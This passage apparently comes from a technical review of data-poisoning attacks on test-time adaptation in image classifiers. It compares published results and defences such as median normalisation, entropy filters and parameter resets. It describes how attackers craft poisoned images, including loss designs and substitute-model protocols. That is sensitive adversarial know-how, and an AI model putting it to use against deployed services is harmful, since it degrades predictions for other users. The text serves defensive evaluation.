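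Hiding the attack makes it less effective but does not stop it. With no perturbation bound, about 16 malicious images in a batch of 200 bring the success rate close to 100% on ImageNet-C. With a bound of 8/255, the attacker needs about 32. An attacker can also make the malicious images look like ordinary bad weather. Wu and colleagues scattered artificial snowflakes at random over clean images and optimised the flakes' intensity and direction. They added these images to batches of snowy images at a 10% ratio and succeeded 64% of the time. Artificial fog succeeded 84% of the time. The stealthy version of the attack, which tries to keep the other predictions correct, succeeded more than 75% of the time on CIFAR-10-C at a 20% ratio and lowered accuracy for the other users by only about two points.

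Two further tests remove some of the attacker's advantages. In the first, the attacker cannot see the other users' images and prepares the attack using substitutes. In the second, the attacker also doesn't know which batch will contain the chosen image, so all the malicious images are identical and their number in that batch varies by chance.

These handicaps greatly reduce the attack's success at a 2.5% ratio. Against recomputed statistics, success fell from 92% to 64% without the other users' images, and to 60% when batches were also random. Against TENT, it fell from 92% to 52% and then 44%. At 5%, success against recomputed statistics stayed at 100% in both tests, and success against TENT fell only to 92%. This is probably because 5% is more than the attack needs on ImageNet-C, so even badly aimed images push the target over the boundary, while 2.5% leaves very little margin.

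These tests only partly relax the assumptions about the attacker's access. The attacker still has the target image and the model's parameters, and also gains access to training data, which the main experiments deny, because the stand-ins are training-set images with the same kind of noise as the target. Both tests use only the Gaussian-noise part of ImageNet-C, which fills 25 batches, so the gap between 64% and 60% is a single trial and too small to be meaningful. Both also cover only targeted attacks, which leaves open how much less effective an indiscriminate attack would be.

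### Raising the error for everyone

Indiscriminate attacks did less dramatic damage. For a model that only recomputes its statistics, a 20% share of poisoned data raised the error rate on benign samples from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 34.5% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, a 10% share raised it from 47.8% to 79.0%. TENT's error rates under attack were slightly lower on all three, at 27.0%, 54.4% and 75.0%.

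At severity 3, adapting improved accuracy by a little over 5 points on CIFAR-10-C and a little over 12 on ImageNet-C. A 5% poisoning ratio lowers accuracy by 5.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, which roughly cancels the benefit of adapting, and by 19.2 points on ImageNet-C, where the operator would have done better with a frozen model. When the images are badly corrupted, adaptation gains more and can outweigh the attack's damage. Guha Majumdar and Saha measured a gain of about 25 points for TENT on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, which is larger than the loss from even a 20% ratio at that severity, if the results carry over from one classifier to another.

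That loss comes from Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, who re-ran the attack at severity 5 with 100 rounds instead of 500. A 20% ratio raised benign error on CIFAR-10-C from 14.9% to 31.0%. With smaller batches at the same ratio, error under attack rose to 40.7% for batches of 32 and 49.9% for batches of 16. Judging by the earlier experiments, clean accuracy depends only weakly on batch size down to 32, so the attack probably caused most of the increase to 40.7%.

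An attacker who poisons every batch might do more harm than one who poisons a single batch, because the changes to γ and β persist. Park and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10-C at a 20% poisoning ratio. With TENT, benign error was 28.1% when only the current batch contained poison and 35.7% when every batch did. But error also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, for the method that only recomputes statistics. That method carries nothing from one batch to the next, so something else in the set-up must account for its rise of about four points. If the same factor affected TENT equally, accumulation explains perhaps three points of TENT's increase.

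A cruder experiment by Wu and colleagues shows that the gradient step can do harm on its own. They attacked test-time training, in which a model updates itself on a side task, predicting how far an image has been rotated. They used a network whose normalisation does not depend on the batch, and turned some of the images upside down. With 5%, 10% and 20% of the images turned, benign error on CIFAR-10-C rose from about 14.5% to 18.8%, 21.0% and 25.4%. The attack required no optimisation or knowledge of the parameters, but the attacker had to know that the model learns from rotations.

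### An attack without the correct labels

Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, object that even a malicious insider would see only the model's predictions, never the correct labels. When they gave the Distribution Invading Attack those predictions instead, it almost stopped working: at a 20% ratio on CIFAR-10-C, benign error rose from 20.0% to 21.0%, compared with 34.1% with correct labels. They attribute this to noise in the predicted labels. Still, the attack weakened surprisingly sharply, given that about 80% of the predictions were correct.

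The objection applies to indiscriminate attacks and to the stealthy version. A plain targeted attack needs only the chosen image and the label the attacker wants for it, so the 99.5% success rate on ImageNet-C does not depend on correct labels. An insider who can read the images could also label them by hand or with a better classifier, though perhaps not fast enough to poison the same batch.

Rifat and colleagues propose the Feature Collapse Attack, which needs no labels. It works on the features, the numbers a network produces just before its final classification layer. Towards the end of training, the features of each class tend to gather tightly around the class average, the class averages sit at equal distances from the overall average, and the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class average. Researchers call this pattern neural collapse. The attack tries to break it,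 with a loss made of three terms:

- The first moves each benign image's features away from the average of the class the model currently assigns it to.
- The second draws all the features towards the average of the whole batch, where the classes are hard to tell apart.
- The third moves each image's features as far as possible from where they were before adaptation, and gives more weight to confident predictions.

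The last of these terms causes most of the damage. On CIFAR-10-C at a 20% ratio, it alone raised the error to 34.3%, compared with 21.2% for the first term alone and 23.2% for the second. All three together raised it to 38.9%. An attacker therefore hardly needs to know the right answers to do a lot of harm. Making the model's internal representation of other people's images change as much as possible is nearly enough.

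The optimisation resembles the earlier loop, with 100 rounds and a perturbation bound of 8/255. It simulates the victim's adaptation in every round, so this attacker does need to know the adaptation method. Rifat and colleagues let the model adapt to benign batches first, then attack the next batch. When the model adapted by recomputing statistics on CIFAR-10-C, benign error averaged over all five severities rose from 20.0% without an attack to 25.1%, 31.2%, 38.8% and 49.8% at poisoning ratios of 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

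In the same set-up, the Distribution Invading Attack with correct labels reached 23.3%, 26.3%, 34.1% and 45.3%. So the attack with less information did more harm, which means that the older one was not making the best use of what it had. Any measured loss in these papers is a lower bound on what the same attacker could achieve. (The advantage disappears on the other two benchmarks, where the two attacks are within about half a point of each other.)

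Rifat and colleagues then gave the attacker the model's architecture and starting parameters but not its updated parameters. At a 20% ratio, the error under attack fell from 38.9% to 36.0% on CIFAR-10-C and from 51.1% to 49.0% on ImageNet-C. They conclude that the attack remains highly effective in a grey-box setting.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The figures just given are for recomputed statistics, where the learned parameters never change, so a grey-box attacker knows exactly as much as a white-box one, and the drop of two or three points must have another cause. With TENT, where the parameters do change, the drop on CIFAR-10-C was also about two points, from 38.0% to 36.0%. Knowing the current parameters may help an attacker very little after a few benign updates. But the attack's loss is still computed on the other users' images, and Rifat and colleagues do not describe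 withholding those. Su and colleagues, who withhold both the current parameters and the other users' images, found much less damage.

Park and colleagues ran a similar test with a targeted attack on TENT, and the missing parameters mattered more. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C at a 20% ratio fell from 72.4% to 53.7%. This makes sense if steering one image to a particular label takes more precision than general disruption.

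### Damage per point of poison

The next table compares the indiscriminate attacks on a common scale. All rows are for models that only recompute their statistics, and both the error and the ratio refer to the poisoned batches. For the Distribution Invading Attack, the severity 3 rows are from Wu and colleagues and the severity 5 rows are from Park and colleagues. The Feature Collapse Attack figures are from Rifat and colleagues.

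| Attack | Benchmark and severity | Poisoning ratio | Benign error, before and after | Rise (points) | Damage per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution Invading, no bound | CIFAR-10-C, 3 | 5% | 10.7% → 15.7% | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Distribution Invading, no bound | CIFAR-10-C, 3 | 20% | 10.7% → 28.0% | 17.3 | 0.9 |
| Distribution Invading, no bound | CIFAR-10-C, 5 | 20% | 14.9% → 31.0% | 16.1 | 0.8 |
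| Distribution Invading, no bound | CIFAR-100-C, 3 | 20% | 34.5% → 58.4% | 23.9 | 1.2 |
| Distribution Invading, no bound | ImageNet-C, 3 | 5% | 48.0% → 67.2% | 19.2 | 3.8 |
| Distribution Invading, no bound | ImageNet-C, 3 | 10% | 47.8% → 79.0% | 31.2 | 3.1 |
| Distribution Invading, no bound | ImageNet-C, 5 | 10% | 66.6% → 81.5% | 14.8 | 1.5 |
| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C, all | 5% | 20.0% → 25.1% | 5.1 | 1.0 |
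| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C, all | 10% | 20.0% → 31.2% | 11.2 | 1.1 |
| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C, all | 20% | 20.0% → 38.8% | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | CIFAR-10-C, all | 40% | 20.0% → 49.8% | 29.8 | 0.7 |
| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | CIFAR-100-C, all | 20% | 51.4% → 64.0% | 12.6 | 0.6 |
| Feature Collapse, 8/255 | ImageNet-C, 3 | 20% | 43.8% → 51.1% | 7.3 | 0.4 |

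On CIFAR-10-C, three groups using different networks, severities and bounds all found that each per cent of poisoned data lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Ten malicious images in a batch of 200 cause about nine extra mistakes among the other 190. That is serious, since ten malicious inputs to a frozen classifier would cause no extra mistakes on the other images. But the loss is about the same size as the poisoned share, so "a large loss from a small share" describes it poorly. It is also close to the b/(1 − b) that Kearns and Li derived for a quite different kind of learner.

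The description fits the original ImageNet-C experiments better, where each malicious image caused the model to misclassify nearly four others. It fits the targeted attacks best, since making 5% of a batch malicious was almost always enough to control the prediction for the chosen image.

### Why the ImageNet-C results differ

On ImageNet-C at severity 3, damage per point is 3.1 in one experiment and 0.4 in another, although the two models start with similar error rates. The choice of attack does not explain the difference, because when Rifat and colleagues ran the Distribution Invading Attack with correct labels on their own model, benign error rose by 7.8 points, about as much as with their own method.

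One difference is that Wu and colleagues let the attacker submit any valid image, while Rifat and colleagues allow changes of at most 8/255. This perturbation bound roughly doubled the number of images needed for a near-certain targeted attack on ImageNet-C, so it may well halve the damage here.

The poisoning ratio also limits the damage per point of poisoned data. If a model is already wrong 47.8% of the time, even the strongest attack can raise its error rate by only 52.2 points. At a 20% ratio, that is at most about 2.6 points of added error for each percentage point of poisoned data.

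The remaining difference is the model's trained weights. Both groups use a ResNet-50, but Wu and colleagues took their weights from RobustBench, a public collection of models for robustness tests, while Rifat and colleagues used the second version of the weights in the torchvision software library. Another of their experiments shows how much the model can matter. With a MobileNet-v2 network, at the same ratio and bound, the Feature Collapse Attack raised benign error by 17.2 points, from 54.2% to 71.4%, more than twice the increase with the ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10-C, the damage was about equal for the two kinds of network.

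These differences, together with the number of rounds (500 versus 100), could plausibly account for most of the gap. How much each contributes is unknown, because no experiment here changes only the ResNet-50 weights. A published damage figure for "ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C" can be wrong by almost a factor of nine for another ResNet-50, so evaluators need to run the attack on the weights the operator will deploy.

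### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training means training a network on images that an attack algorithm has altered to fool it, so that small changes to the input have less effect on its output. Wu and colleagues started with two ResNet-50s trained this way. With eight malicious images in a batch of 200 (4%), the success rate of targeted attacks on ImageNet-C was about 80 percentage points lower than with a standard model, but it was back above 70% with 32 malicious images (16%). Adversarially trained models are usually less accurate on corrupted images, but once both kinds of model had adapted, their accuracy on ImageNet-C was similar.

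Adversarial training worked better in Rifat and colleagues' experiments than their description of existing defences as almost ineffective suggests. A wide ResNet trained on perturbations of up to 8/255 went from 19.2% to 21.4% benign error on CIFAR-10-C under the Feature Collapse Attack with the same bound. The error reached 23.5% when the attacker was instead limited in the total change to an image, a type of limit the model had not been trained against. Both increases are small compared with the 18.9 points that their standard ResNet-32 lost, though the two networks differ in more than their training.

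Their stronger objection is that adversarial training raises error even when there is no attack. On CIFAR-100-C, the adversarially trained model had 42.0% error without an attack, against 31.3% for a standard model. AugMix trains a network on mixtures of randomly distorted images to help it cope with corruption, and is not designed to resist attackers. A wide ResNet trained with AugMix had 29.3% error on CIFAR-100-C without an attack and 36.4% with one, so even under attack it made fewer mistakes than the adversarially trained model did without one.

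On CIFAR-10-C, the choice between the AugMix model and the adversarially trained model depends on how often attacks occur. Attacks raise the AugMix model's error from 15.4% to 24.3% and the adversarially trained model's from 19.2% to 21.4%. If a share s of batches contain 20% poison, the average errors in percent are about 15.4 + 8.9s and 19.2 + 2.2s, so adversarial training gives the lower average only when s is above about 57%. An operator who cares about the worst batch, or about targeted attacks, might choose it even when s is lower.

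### Blending in training-time statistics

An attacker cannot alter the normalisation statistics that a network stored during training. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest mixing them with those of the batch,

μ = τ·μ(training) + (1 − τ)·μ(batch),

and mixing the variances in the same way. With τ = 0 the model adapts fully, and with τ = 1 it uses only the training values and the batch cannot affect it through this route. In the invented channel from earlier, τ = 0.6 would put a benign activation of 1 at 0.47 instead of 0.21, assuming the training statistics fit the benign data.

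On ImageNet-C at a 10% ratio, setting τ to 0.6 reduced targeted success to about 20% for adversarially trained models, with little loss of accuracy. Wu and colleagues also noticed that the attack distorts the last few normalisation layers far more than the others, so they used only training statistics in those layers. For a standard model, the two measures together cut success by about 50 points, but by only about 20 points at a 20% ratio.

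Blending looks much weaker against indiscriminate attacks. Park and colleagues tested a version of this defence on CIFAR-10-C at a 20% ratio. The success rate of targeted attacks fell from 83.9% to 33.9%, but the error under an indiscriminate attack fell only from 31.0% to 28.0%. Rifat and colleagues saw a similarly small effect with their own attack, where a weight of 0.8 on the training statistics reduced the error from 38.9% to 34.2%. They also found that the best weight differs between adaptation methods, so an operator would have to tune it without labelled data.

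Blending may protect somewhat better than these figures suggest. A heavily blended model adapts less, so it makes more mistakes even without an attacker, and those mistakes probably account for some of the 34.2% error. Working out how much would require the error rate without an attack at each blending weight.

### Median batch normalisation

Park and colleagues' method, MedBN, replaces the batch mean in each channel with the median. It requires no retraining and works with any adaptation method that uses batch statistics. The table shows its effect on a model that only recomputes its statistics, at severity 5, with 20% poisoned data on the CIFAR benchmarks and 10% on ImageNet-C.

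| Benchmark | Normalisation | Error, no attack | Error, indiscriminate attack | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Mean | 14.9% | 31.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Median | 15.2% | 22.3% | 19.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mean | 40.1% | 59.8% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Median | 40.8% | 48.6% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Mean | 66.6% | 81.5% | 97.8% |
| ImageNet-C | Median | 69.6% | 69.7% | 0.4% |

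If these results hold up, MedBN removes more than half of the damage on the CIFAR benchmarks and nearly all of it on ImageNet-C, but lowers performance by up to three points when there is no attack.

MedBN is open to doubt in theory, though, because its scale is still an ordinary average, the mean squared distance from the median, which one extreme value can inflate without limit. In the invented channel, MedBN would turn a benign activation of 1 into about 0.38, which is better than the 0.21 under ordinary normalisation but far from the 0.88 that a robust scale would give. It corrects the shift but not the compression, so two benign activations 1 apart end up 0.41 apart, compared with 0.42 under ordinary normalisation. Park and colleagues tried the median absolute deviation as the scale. It cut targeted success on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, but they rejected it because it raised the unattacked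 error on ImageNet-C from 69.6% to 85.1%.

Rifat and colleagues raise a practical objection to MedBN. In Park and colleagues' tests, the attacker knows that the defence uses the median and optimises the malicious images through it. Rifat and colleagues instead build the images against a copy of the model with ordinary normalisation, then submit them to a model with MedBN. They report that MedBN is largely ineffective against these images.

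An attacker who works from the wrong model of the victim should do worse. If that attacker does better, it is probably because optimising through a median is difficult. At any moment the median depends on only one or two of the values in a channel, so the optimiser gets no guidance on how to change the rest. The low success rates would then partly reflect a poor search. Park and colleagues included an attack designed to get around their defence, which pulls the median of the malicious images towards that of the benign ones. But with TENT, it was weaker than the original attack even against ordinary normalisation (31.9% success compared with 72.4%), so withstanding it is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

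The two papers also differ in their attacks, networks and perturbation bounds, which may explain part of the contradiction. Running the original attack against ordinary normalisation and transferring its images to MedBN would resolve most of it. Until then, an evaluator should treat the figures in the table as the best case for MedBN and test MedBN with transferred images.

### Filters and moving averages

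Several adaptation methods skip images on which the model is uncertain, but this fails to exclude most malicious images because they tend to produce confident predictions. Park and colleagues looked at two filters, one that rejects high-entropy predictions and one that rejects low-confidence predictions. Poisoned images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained. Rifat and colleagues likewise found that most of their malicious images produced low-entropy predictions.

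Even a perfect filter of this kind would not fully protect the model. It decides which images contribute to the gradient step, but the rejected images have already passed through the network and affected the batch statistics, and the Distribution Invading Attack works mainly through those statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, EATA, which filters by entropy, lost 17.1 points to the Feature Collapse Attack, while TENT, which doesn't filter, lost 18.2.

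The evidence on SoTTA, which rejects low-confidence images, is contradictory. Under the Distribution Invading Attack with 20% poison on CIFAR-10-C, Park and colleagues measured a benign error of 20.4% for SoTTA and 28.1% for TENT, while Rifat and colleagues measured 34.4% for SoTTA and 33.6% for TENT. Park and colleagues attribute SoTTA's resistance to a moving average of the normalisation statistics. Rifat and colleagues' implementation may have omitted this average, since the filter alone probably would not help much.

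Park and colleagues also tested a moving average by itself, keeping 80% of the old statistics at each batch. When only one batch contained poison, benign error on CIFAR-10-C was 21.7%, 9.4 points lower than with freshly computed statistics. When every batch contained poison, the error was 28.8% and the advantage shrank to 6.5 points. This fits the earlier calculation, in which smoothing weakens a brief attack but only delays a sustained one.

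## Laboratory attacks with limited knowledge and access

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) measures how much harm an ordinary user of an image-recognition service can do without seeing its live parameters or other customers' images. Such a user can download a public model, craft images on their own computer and submit them to the service. The paper's family of attacks, called TePA, assumes the attacker knows which adaptation method the service runs and has some images that resemble its training data. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or parameters and never sees its outputs.

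### Attacks prepared on a substitute model

The attacker trains a substitute model and crafts images that disturb it, in the hope that they will disturb the real model too. Against TENT on ResNets, the substitute was a VGG-11, a network of a different design that had learned from different pictures. No pixel could change by more than 32/255. The attacker's aim depends on the adaptation method:

- TENT minimises entropy, so the images raise the entropy of the substitute's predictions. The same images serve against RPL, a relative of TENT whose loss is less sensitive to wrong predictions.
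- Test-time training learns from its rotation task, so the images make the substitute guess wrongly at all four rotations.
- DUA keeps running normalisation statistics and updates them after every single image. Random noise is enough to upset it, and the attacker needs no substitute.

In their headline result, Cong and colleagues used ten poisoned images to cut a ResNet-50's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images from 76.2% to 41.8%. The model adapted with DUA, although the paper's introduction attributes the same drop to test-time training. The ten images were all the data the model had adapted to, so the poisoning ratio was 100%. The researchers then froze the model and tested it on 1,000 clean images. Because the model didn't learn from those images, they shouldn't count toward the ratio. Including them would lower it to about 1% and give a loss of about 35 accuracy points per percentage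 point of poisoned data.

Ten images suffice because of how DUA updates its running statistics. Each new image is given a weight, which starts near 0.1 and shrinks by about 6% per image towards a minimum of 0.005. After ten images, those images account for more than half of the total weight. An operator who adapts a model briefly and then freezes it therefore gives great influence to whoever submits the first few images.

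The order of poisoned and benign images can matter as much as their ratio. Cong and colleagues fed another DUA model 500 of each and tested it on blurred CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy ended at 66.2% when the poisoned images came first and 44.4% when they came last. By the time the second group arrived, each image's weight was near its minimum, at which 500 images replace roughly nine tenths of the old statistics, so the model mostly reflected whichever group came last. The damage from this attack is therefore temporary if enough ordinary traffic follows it.

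Attacking TENT took far more poisoned data. Forty consecutive batches of 200 poisoned images, 8,000 in all, lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10-C by 12.5 points on images with fog and 15.2 points on images with altered contrast. RPL's accuracy fell by 7.7 and 10.1 points on the same two image types.

Cong and colleagues also mixed poison into an ordinary stream. At a 20% ratio, TENT lost 2.9 points on uncorrupted images, 4.9 in fog, 6.6 on blurred images and 11.6 at altered contrast. That is between 0.15 and 0.6 points per percentage point of poison, compared with about 1 for the insiders of the last section on CIFAR-10-C. Part of the gap comes from measurement, because Cong and colleagues tested TENT on batches that contained only benign images. The poison could therefore act only through the learned scale and shift, γ and β, and not through the batch statistics.

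The researchers tried four defences on a model that uses test-time training. Three failed, namely reducing the images' colour depth, resizing them at random and compressing them. Adversarial training did stop the poison from lowering accuracy, although the paper's summary of contributions lists it among the failures. This defence also lowered the model's accuracy when there was no attack and made each round of training take about 13 times as long.

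### A protocol for a realistic outsider

Su and colleagues object that an attacker can rarely poison a service before anyone else uses it. The attacker they study can't see the current parameters or other people's queries, and must attack while the service is in use. Every query counts against the attacker's budget, because a provider could notice one user who keeps probing the model.

In two respects their attacker has more than TePA's. This one knows the victim's architecture and starting parameters, and receives the probabilities that the live model assigns to each submitted image. The attack uses those replies to keep a substitute model up to date:

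1. The attacker starts with a copy of the public model as the substitute.
2. The attacker takes a batch of labelled images of their own and changes the pixels in 40 small steps, using the substitute to work out which changes help.
3. The attacker submits the finished images once and receives the live model's probabilities for them.
4. Ten training steps move the substitute's probabilities on those images towards the live model's.
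5. The attacker crafts the next batch on the updated substitute.

The 40 steps in the second stage all run on the attacker's own computer, so the provider sees each image only once.

The substitute works nearly as well as the live model. Under the attack that Su and colleagues designed against uncertain predictions, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C reached 73.9% when the attacker used the substitute and 73.6% when the attacker used the live model. Under their other attack, EATA's error reached 45.2% using the substitute and 52.3% using the live model. Even an attacker who never updated the substitute could raise TENT's error to 63.0% with a simpler version of the first attack. So keeping the current parameters secret protects TENT very little. An operator could weaken the substitute by returning only a label, or nothing, but the 63.0% result suggests that this wouldn't protect TENT either.

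### Making poisoned images resemble benign ones

An attacker who cannot see other users' images must make the model learn wrong answers that carry over to those images. Su and colleagues found that ordinary attack methods do this badly because the altered images produce internal features far from those of any benign image. The model then learns wrong answers for features that benign images never produce.

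Their remedy is to penalise poisoned images whose features differ from those of the unaltered originals. At each intermediate layer, just before normalisation, they summarise the features of each image and its original by a mean and a covariance. The penalty grows with the distance between the two summaries, measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, and its weight increases during the optimisation for as long as the mismatch persists. The attacker looks for images that the model gets wrong in its final layers while its earlier layers process them almost as usual. If poisoned and benign images have the same features, errors on the poisoned images should carry over to the benign ones.

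The penalty matters most for attacks that use confident predictions. TENT's error under that attack rose from 20.2% to 54.1% with the penalty, but barely changed without it. For the attack that uses uncertain predictions, adding the penalty changed TENT's error by about one point, but on CIFAR-100-C it raised the error of SAR, which filters out uncertain images, from 31.7% to 56.1%.

### The two attack objectives

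The high-entropy attack targets methods such as TENT that make every prediction more confident. It changes an image until the substitute model gives the true class a probability near zero and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes, about 11% each when there are ten classes in total. Because the true class starts with almost no probability, TENT then makes the model more confident in a wrong class.

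Su and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the large gradients that uncertain images produce. This can't be quite right, because the gradient of the entropy with respect to the network's class scores is zero when the network divides its probability evenly among the classes. More likely, the crafted images only come close to an even split, and each update enlarges the small lead that some wrong class already has.

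A filter that rejects uncertain images would block this attack, so the low-entropy attack makes the model confidently wrong instead. The attacker assigns each class a different wrong class that the model tends to confuse with it. Without this one-to-one pairing, the model would put most poisoned images in the same class, and some adaptation methods would give those images less weight because the class appears too often.

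Fooling a frozen classifier is a different task from poisoning an adaptive one. Images made with a standard attack, which maximises the classifier's error, left TENT with an error rate of 18.6%, slightly lower than the 19.7% without an attack. An evaluator who tests with off-the-shelf adversarial images could easily conclude that TENT is safe.

### Results with half of the stream poisoned

The table shows error rates on benign data from CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, with poisoned batches spread evenly through the stream. A model that never adapts has an error rate of 43.8%.

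| Method | No attack | High-entropy attack | Low-entropy attack | Larger rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7% | 73.9% | 54.1% | 54.1 |
| RPL | 21.0% | 72.4% | 52.0% | 51.4 |
| EATA | 18.0% | 29.7% | 45.2% | 27.2 |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 18.7% | 34.0% | 16.6 |
| SAR | 18.9% | 24.6% | 26.8% | 7.9 |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 17.5% | 18.1% | 1.7 |
| ROID | 16.4% | 17.0% | 19.1% | 2.7 |

CoTTA learns from the predictions of a slowly averaged copy of itself, randomly distorts its inputs and occasionally resets some parameters to their starting values. ROID repeatedly blends the current model with the original. Neither method lost as much as 3 points under any of the seven attacks that Su and colleagues tried on this schedule, and both stayed far better than a frozen model. TENT, RPL and EATA ended up worse than a frozen model.

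CoTTA and ROID are less robust outside these conditions. When the attacker concentrated the same number of poisoned batches in a short burst, CoTTA's error rose by up to 4.7 points and ROID's by up to 4.3. On ImageNet-C, a burst raised CoTTA's error from 62.5% to 72.4%. This burst used the standard attack that had failed against TENT, so the best attack on one method is a poor guide to the best attack on another.

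On ImageNet-C, all four methods tested stayed below the frozen model's error of about 82%, even though the attacker supplied half of the stream. TENT had the highest error of the four, at 78.0%.

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are more robust than earlier work claimed. That conclusion is fair for CoTTA and ROID, but for TENT on CIFAR-10-C it holds only for the older attacks, which raised TENT's error to at most 40.3% under the new protocol. Su and colleagues' own attack raised it to 73.9% under the same restrictions.

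### What happens at lower ratios

Half of all traffic is a very large share, and a reader could miss it in the main results. The appendix tests lower ratios for three methods on CIFAR-10-C. Each cell gives the benign error without and with the attack, followed by the damage per point in brackets.

| Method and attack | 10% poisoned | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, high-entropy | 20.7% → 39.2% (1.8) | 20.4% → 62.2% (2.1) | 19.7% → 73.9% (1.1) |
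| TENT, low-entropy | 20.7% → 22.4% (0.2) | 20.4% → 27.6% (0.4) | 19.7% → 54.1% (0.7) |
| EATA, low-entropy | 18.0% → 22.2% (0.4) | 17.8% → 28.3% (0.5) | 18.0% → 45.2% (0.5) |
| SAR, low-entropy | 19.0% → 19.9% (0.1) | 18.9% → 21.3% (0.1) | 18.9% → 26.8% (0.2) |

For TENT, these results are evidence against the claim that earlier work overstated the risk. Park and colleagues gave their inside attacker the live parameters, the other users' images and unlimited changes to each pixel. At a 20% ratio and the same severity, TENT's error reached 35.7%. Su and colleagues gave their outside attacker none of these advantages except fairly generous pixel changes, yet the error reached 62.2%. The networks and streams differ, but the gap is large. The most likely reason is that the insider's images target the current batch, while the outsider's target what the model learns, and that damage accumulates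 over a long stream.

With 10% of the data poisoned, TENT still performs better than a frozen model. Linear interpolation between the 10% and 20% results suggests that TENT falls to the frozen model's 43.8% at about 12%, but this is a rough estimate because so few ratios were tested. The attack barely affects SAR at either ratio. At these shares, the choice of method therefore matters more than what the attacker knows.

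The table has no results for ratios of 1% or 0.1%. If damage stayed proportional to the ratio, TENT would lose about 1.8 points at 1%. It may well lose less, because under both attacks its damage more than doubled when the ratio doubled from 10% to 20%. But an attacker who poisons 1% of a stream twenty times as long submits as many poisoned images as one who poisons 20% of the original. Depending on the method, the effect of each image may fade before the next one arrives, and an evaluator would need to run the longer stream to find out. The lower-ratio test didn't include CoTTA and ROID, but they lost little at 50%, so a large loss at 10% is unlikely in these conditions.

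### How much the pixel limit gives away

Su and colleagues argue that heavy corruption hides pixel changes of up to 0.3, far above the usual limit of 8/255, because the original images are already noisy or blurred. This argument applies only while images are heavily corrupted, and they report no results at a stricter limit. Cong and colleagues compared limits of 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255, and found that attacks with larger limits did more damage with all four adaptation methods.

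It is debatable whether a limit of 0.3 favours the attacker. Someone who submits their own pictures can send whatever they like, so any limit restricts them. The limit describes a real constraint only if a person or program inspects the inputs and rejects strange ones. An operator without such inspection should test with no limit, and one who has it should test against the actual inspection instead of a conventional number. An operator with strict inspection can't learn from these results how much damage a 10% share would do.

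### Separate batches and shared batches

Another condition of the protocol favours the defender. Su and colleagues define a batch as a mixture of the attacker's and other users' images, but they describe their schedule as poisoned batches placed between benign ones. If the benign batches contain no poisoned images, the model never normalises the two kinds together, and the attacker can't use the fast route, through μ and σ.

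This would explain why the Distribution Invading Attack, which works mainly through shared batch statistics, did so poorly in Su and colleagues' comparison. They note that such an attack has little effect when its images are in a separate batch. Some of the reduction in damage that they attribute to realistic limits on the attacker's knowledge may therefore come from the batching.

The distinction matters in practice because the operator controls how batches are filled. Filling each batch with one customer's images closes the fast route, but a service that batches whatever images arrive leaves it open. The small losses of CoTTA and ROID are not yet evidence that such a service is safe. Running the same attacks with 10% of every batch poisoned, and again with every tenth batch entirely poisoned, would measure the difference at the same overall ratio.

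### Thresholds, augmentation, averaging and resets

To find out what protects the robust methods, Su and colleagues added components of those methods to plain entropy minimisation. The table shows benign error on CIFAR-10-C with half of the stream poisoned.

| Defences | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
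| Threshold, augmentation and moving average | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All of these and parameter resets | 20.4% | 20.3% |
| Parameter resets only | 29.7% | 50.7% |

The threshold excludes any image with an entropy above 0.05 log K from the update, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, an image needs a leading-class probability of at least about 97.5% to be included. Augmentation distorts each image at random and trains the model to give the same answer for both versions, which tends to break up carefully arranged pixel changes. The moving average keeps 0.999 of an older copy of the model at each step and uses that copy to guide learning. The reset gives each parameter a 1% chance of returning to its starting value at every update, so a parameter keeps its accumulated changes for about 100 updates on average.

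With the first three defences in place, error under either attack is about 20%, close to TENT's error without an attack. This is encouraging because the defences need little compute and no labels.

The table doesn't support every conclusion that Su and colleagues draw from it. They call the moving average very effective, but they added it after the other two defences, when it could remove only 3.8 points of error in one column and 0.3 in the other. It may do much more by itself, or little against a sustained attack, which averaging only delays. Augmentation also never appears without the threshold. Besides the threshold, only resets have their own row, and they look underrated. Against the low-entropy attack, resets alone left an error of 29.7%, compared with 46.2% for the threshold.

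The attacks also stayed the same while the defences changed. An attacker who expects augmentation can prepare images that survive it, and we can't infer from this table how well augmentation would work against such an attacker.

### Can an entropy filter stop poisoned images?

The threshold cut the error under the high-entropy attack from 73.9% to 35.9%. But Rifat and colleagues reported in 2025 that most of their poisoned images had low entropy and would pass such a filter. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) finds that its crafted images have lower entropy than benign ones.

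These findings are compatible because the threshold worked well only against the attack that depends on images the model is uncertain about. Against the low-entropy attack, it reduced the error only from 54.1% to 46.2%. EATA, which has its own entropy filter, shows the same pattern, with 29.7% error under the high-entropy attack and 45.2% under the low-entropy one. A filter seems to force the attacker to switch to images the model is confident about, which reduces the damage but falls well short of eliminating it.

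Batching could explain the rest of the disagreement. A filter removes all the influence of poisoned images that fill their own batch, but when they share a batch with clean images, even rejected images shift the normalisation statistics.

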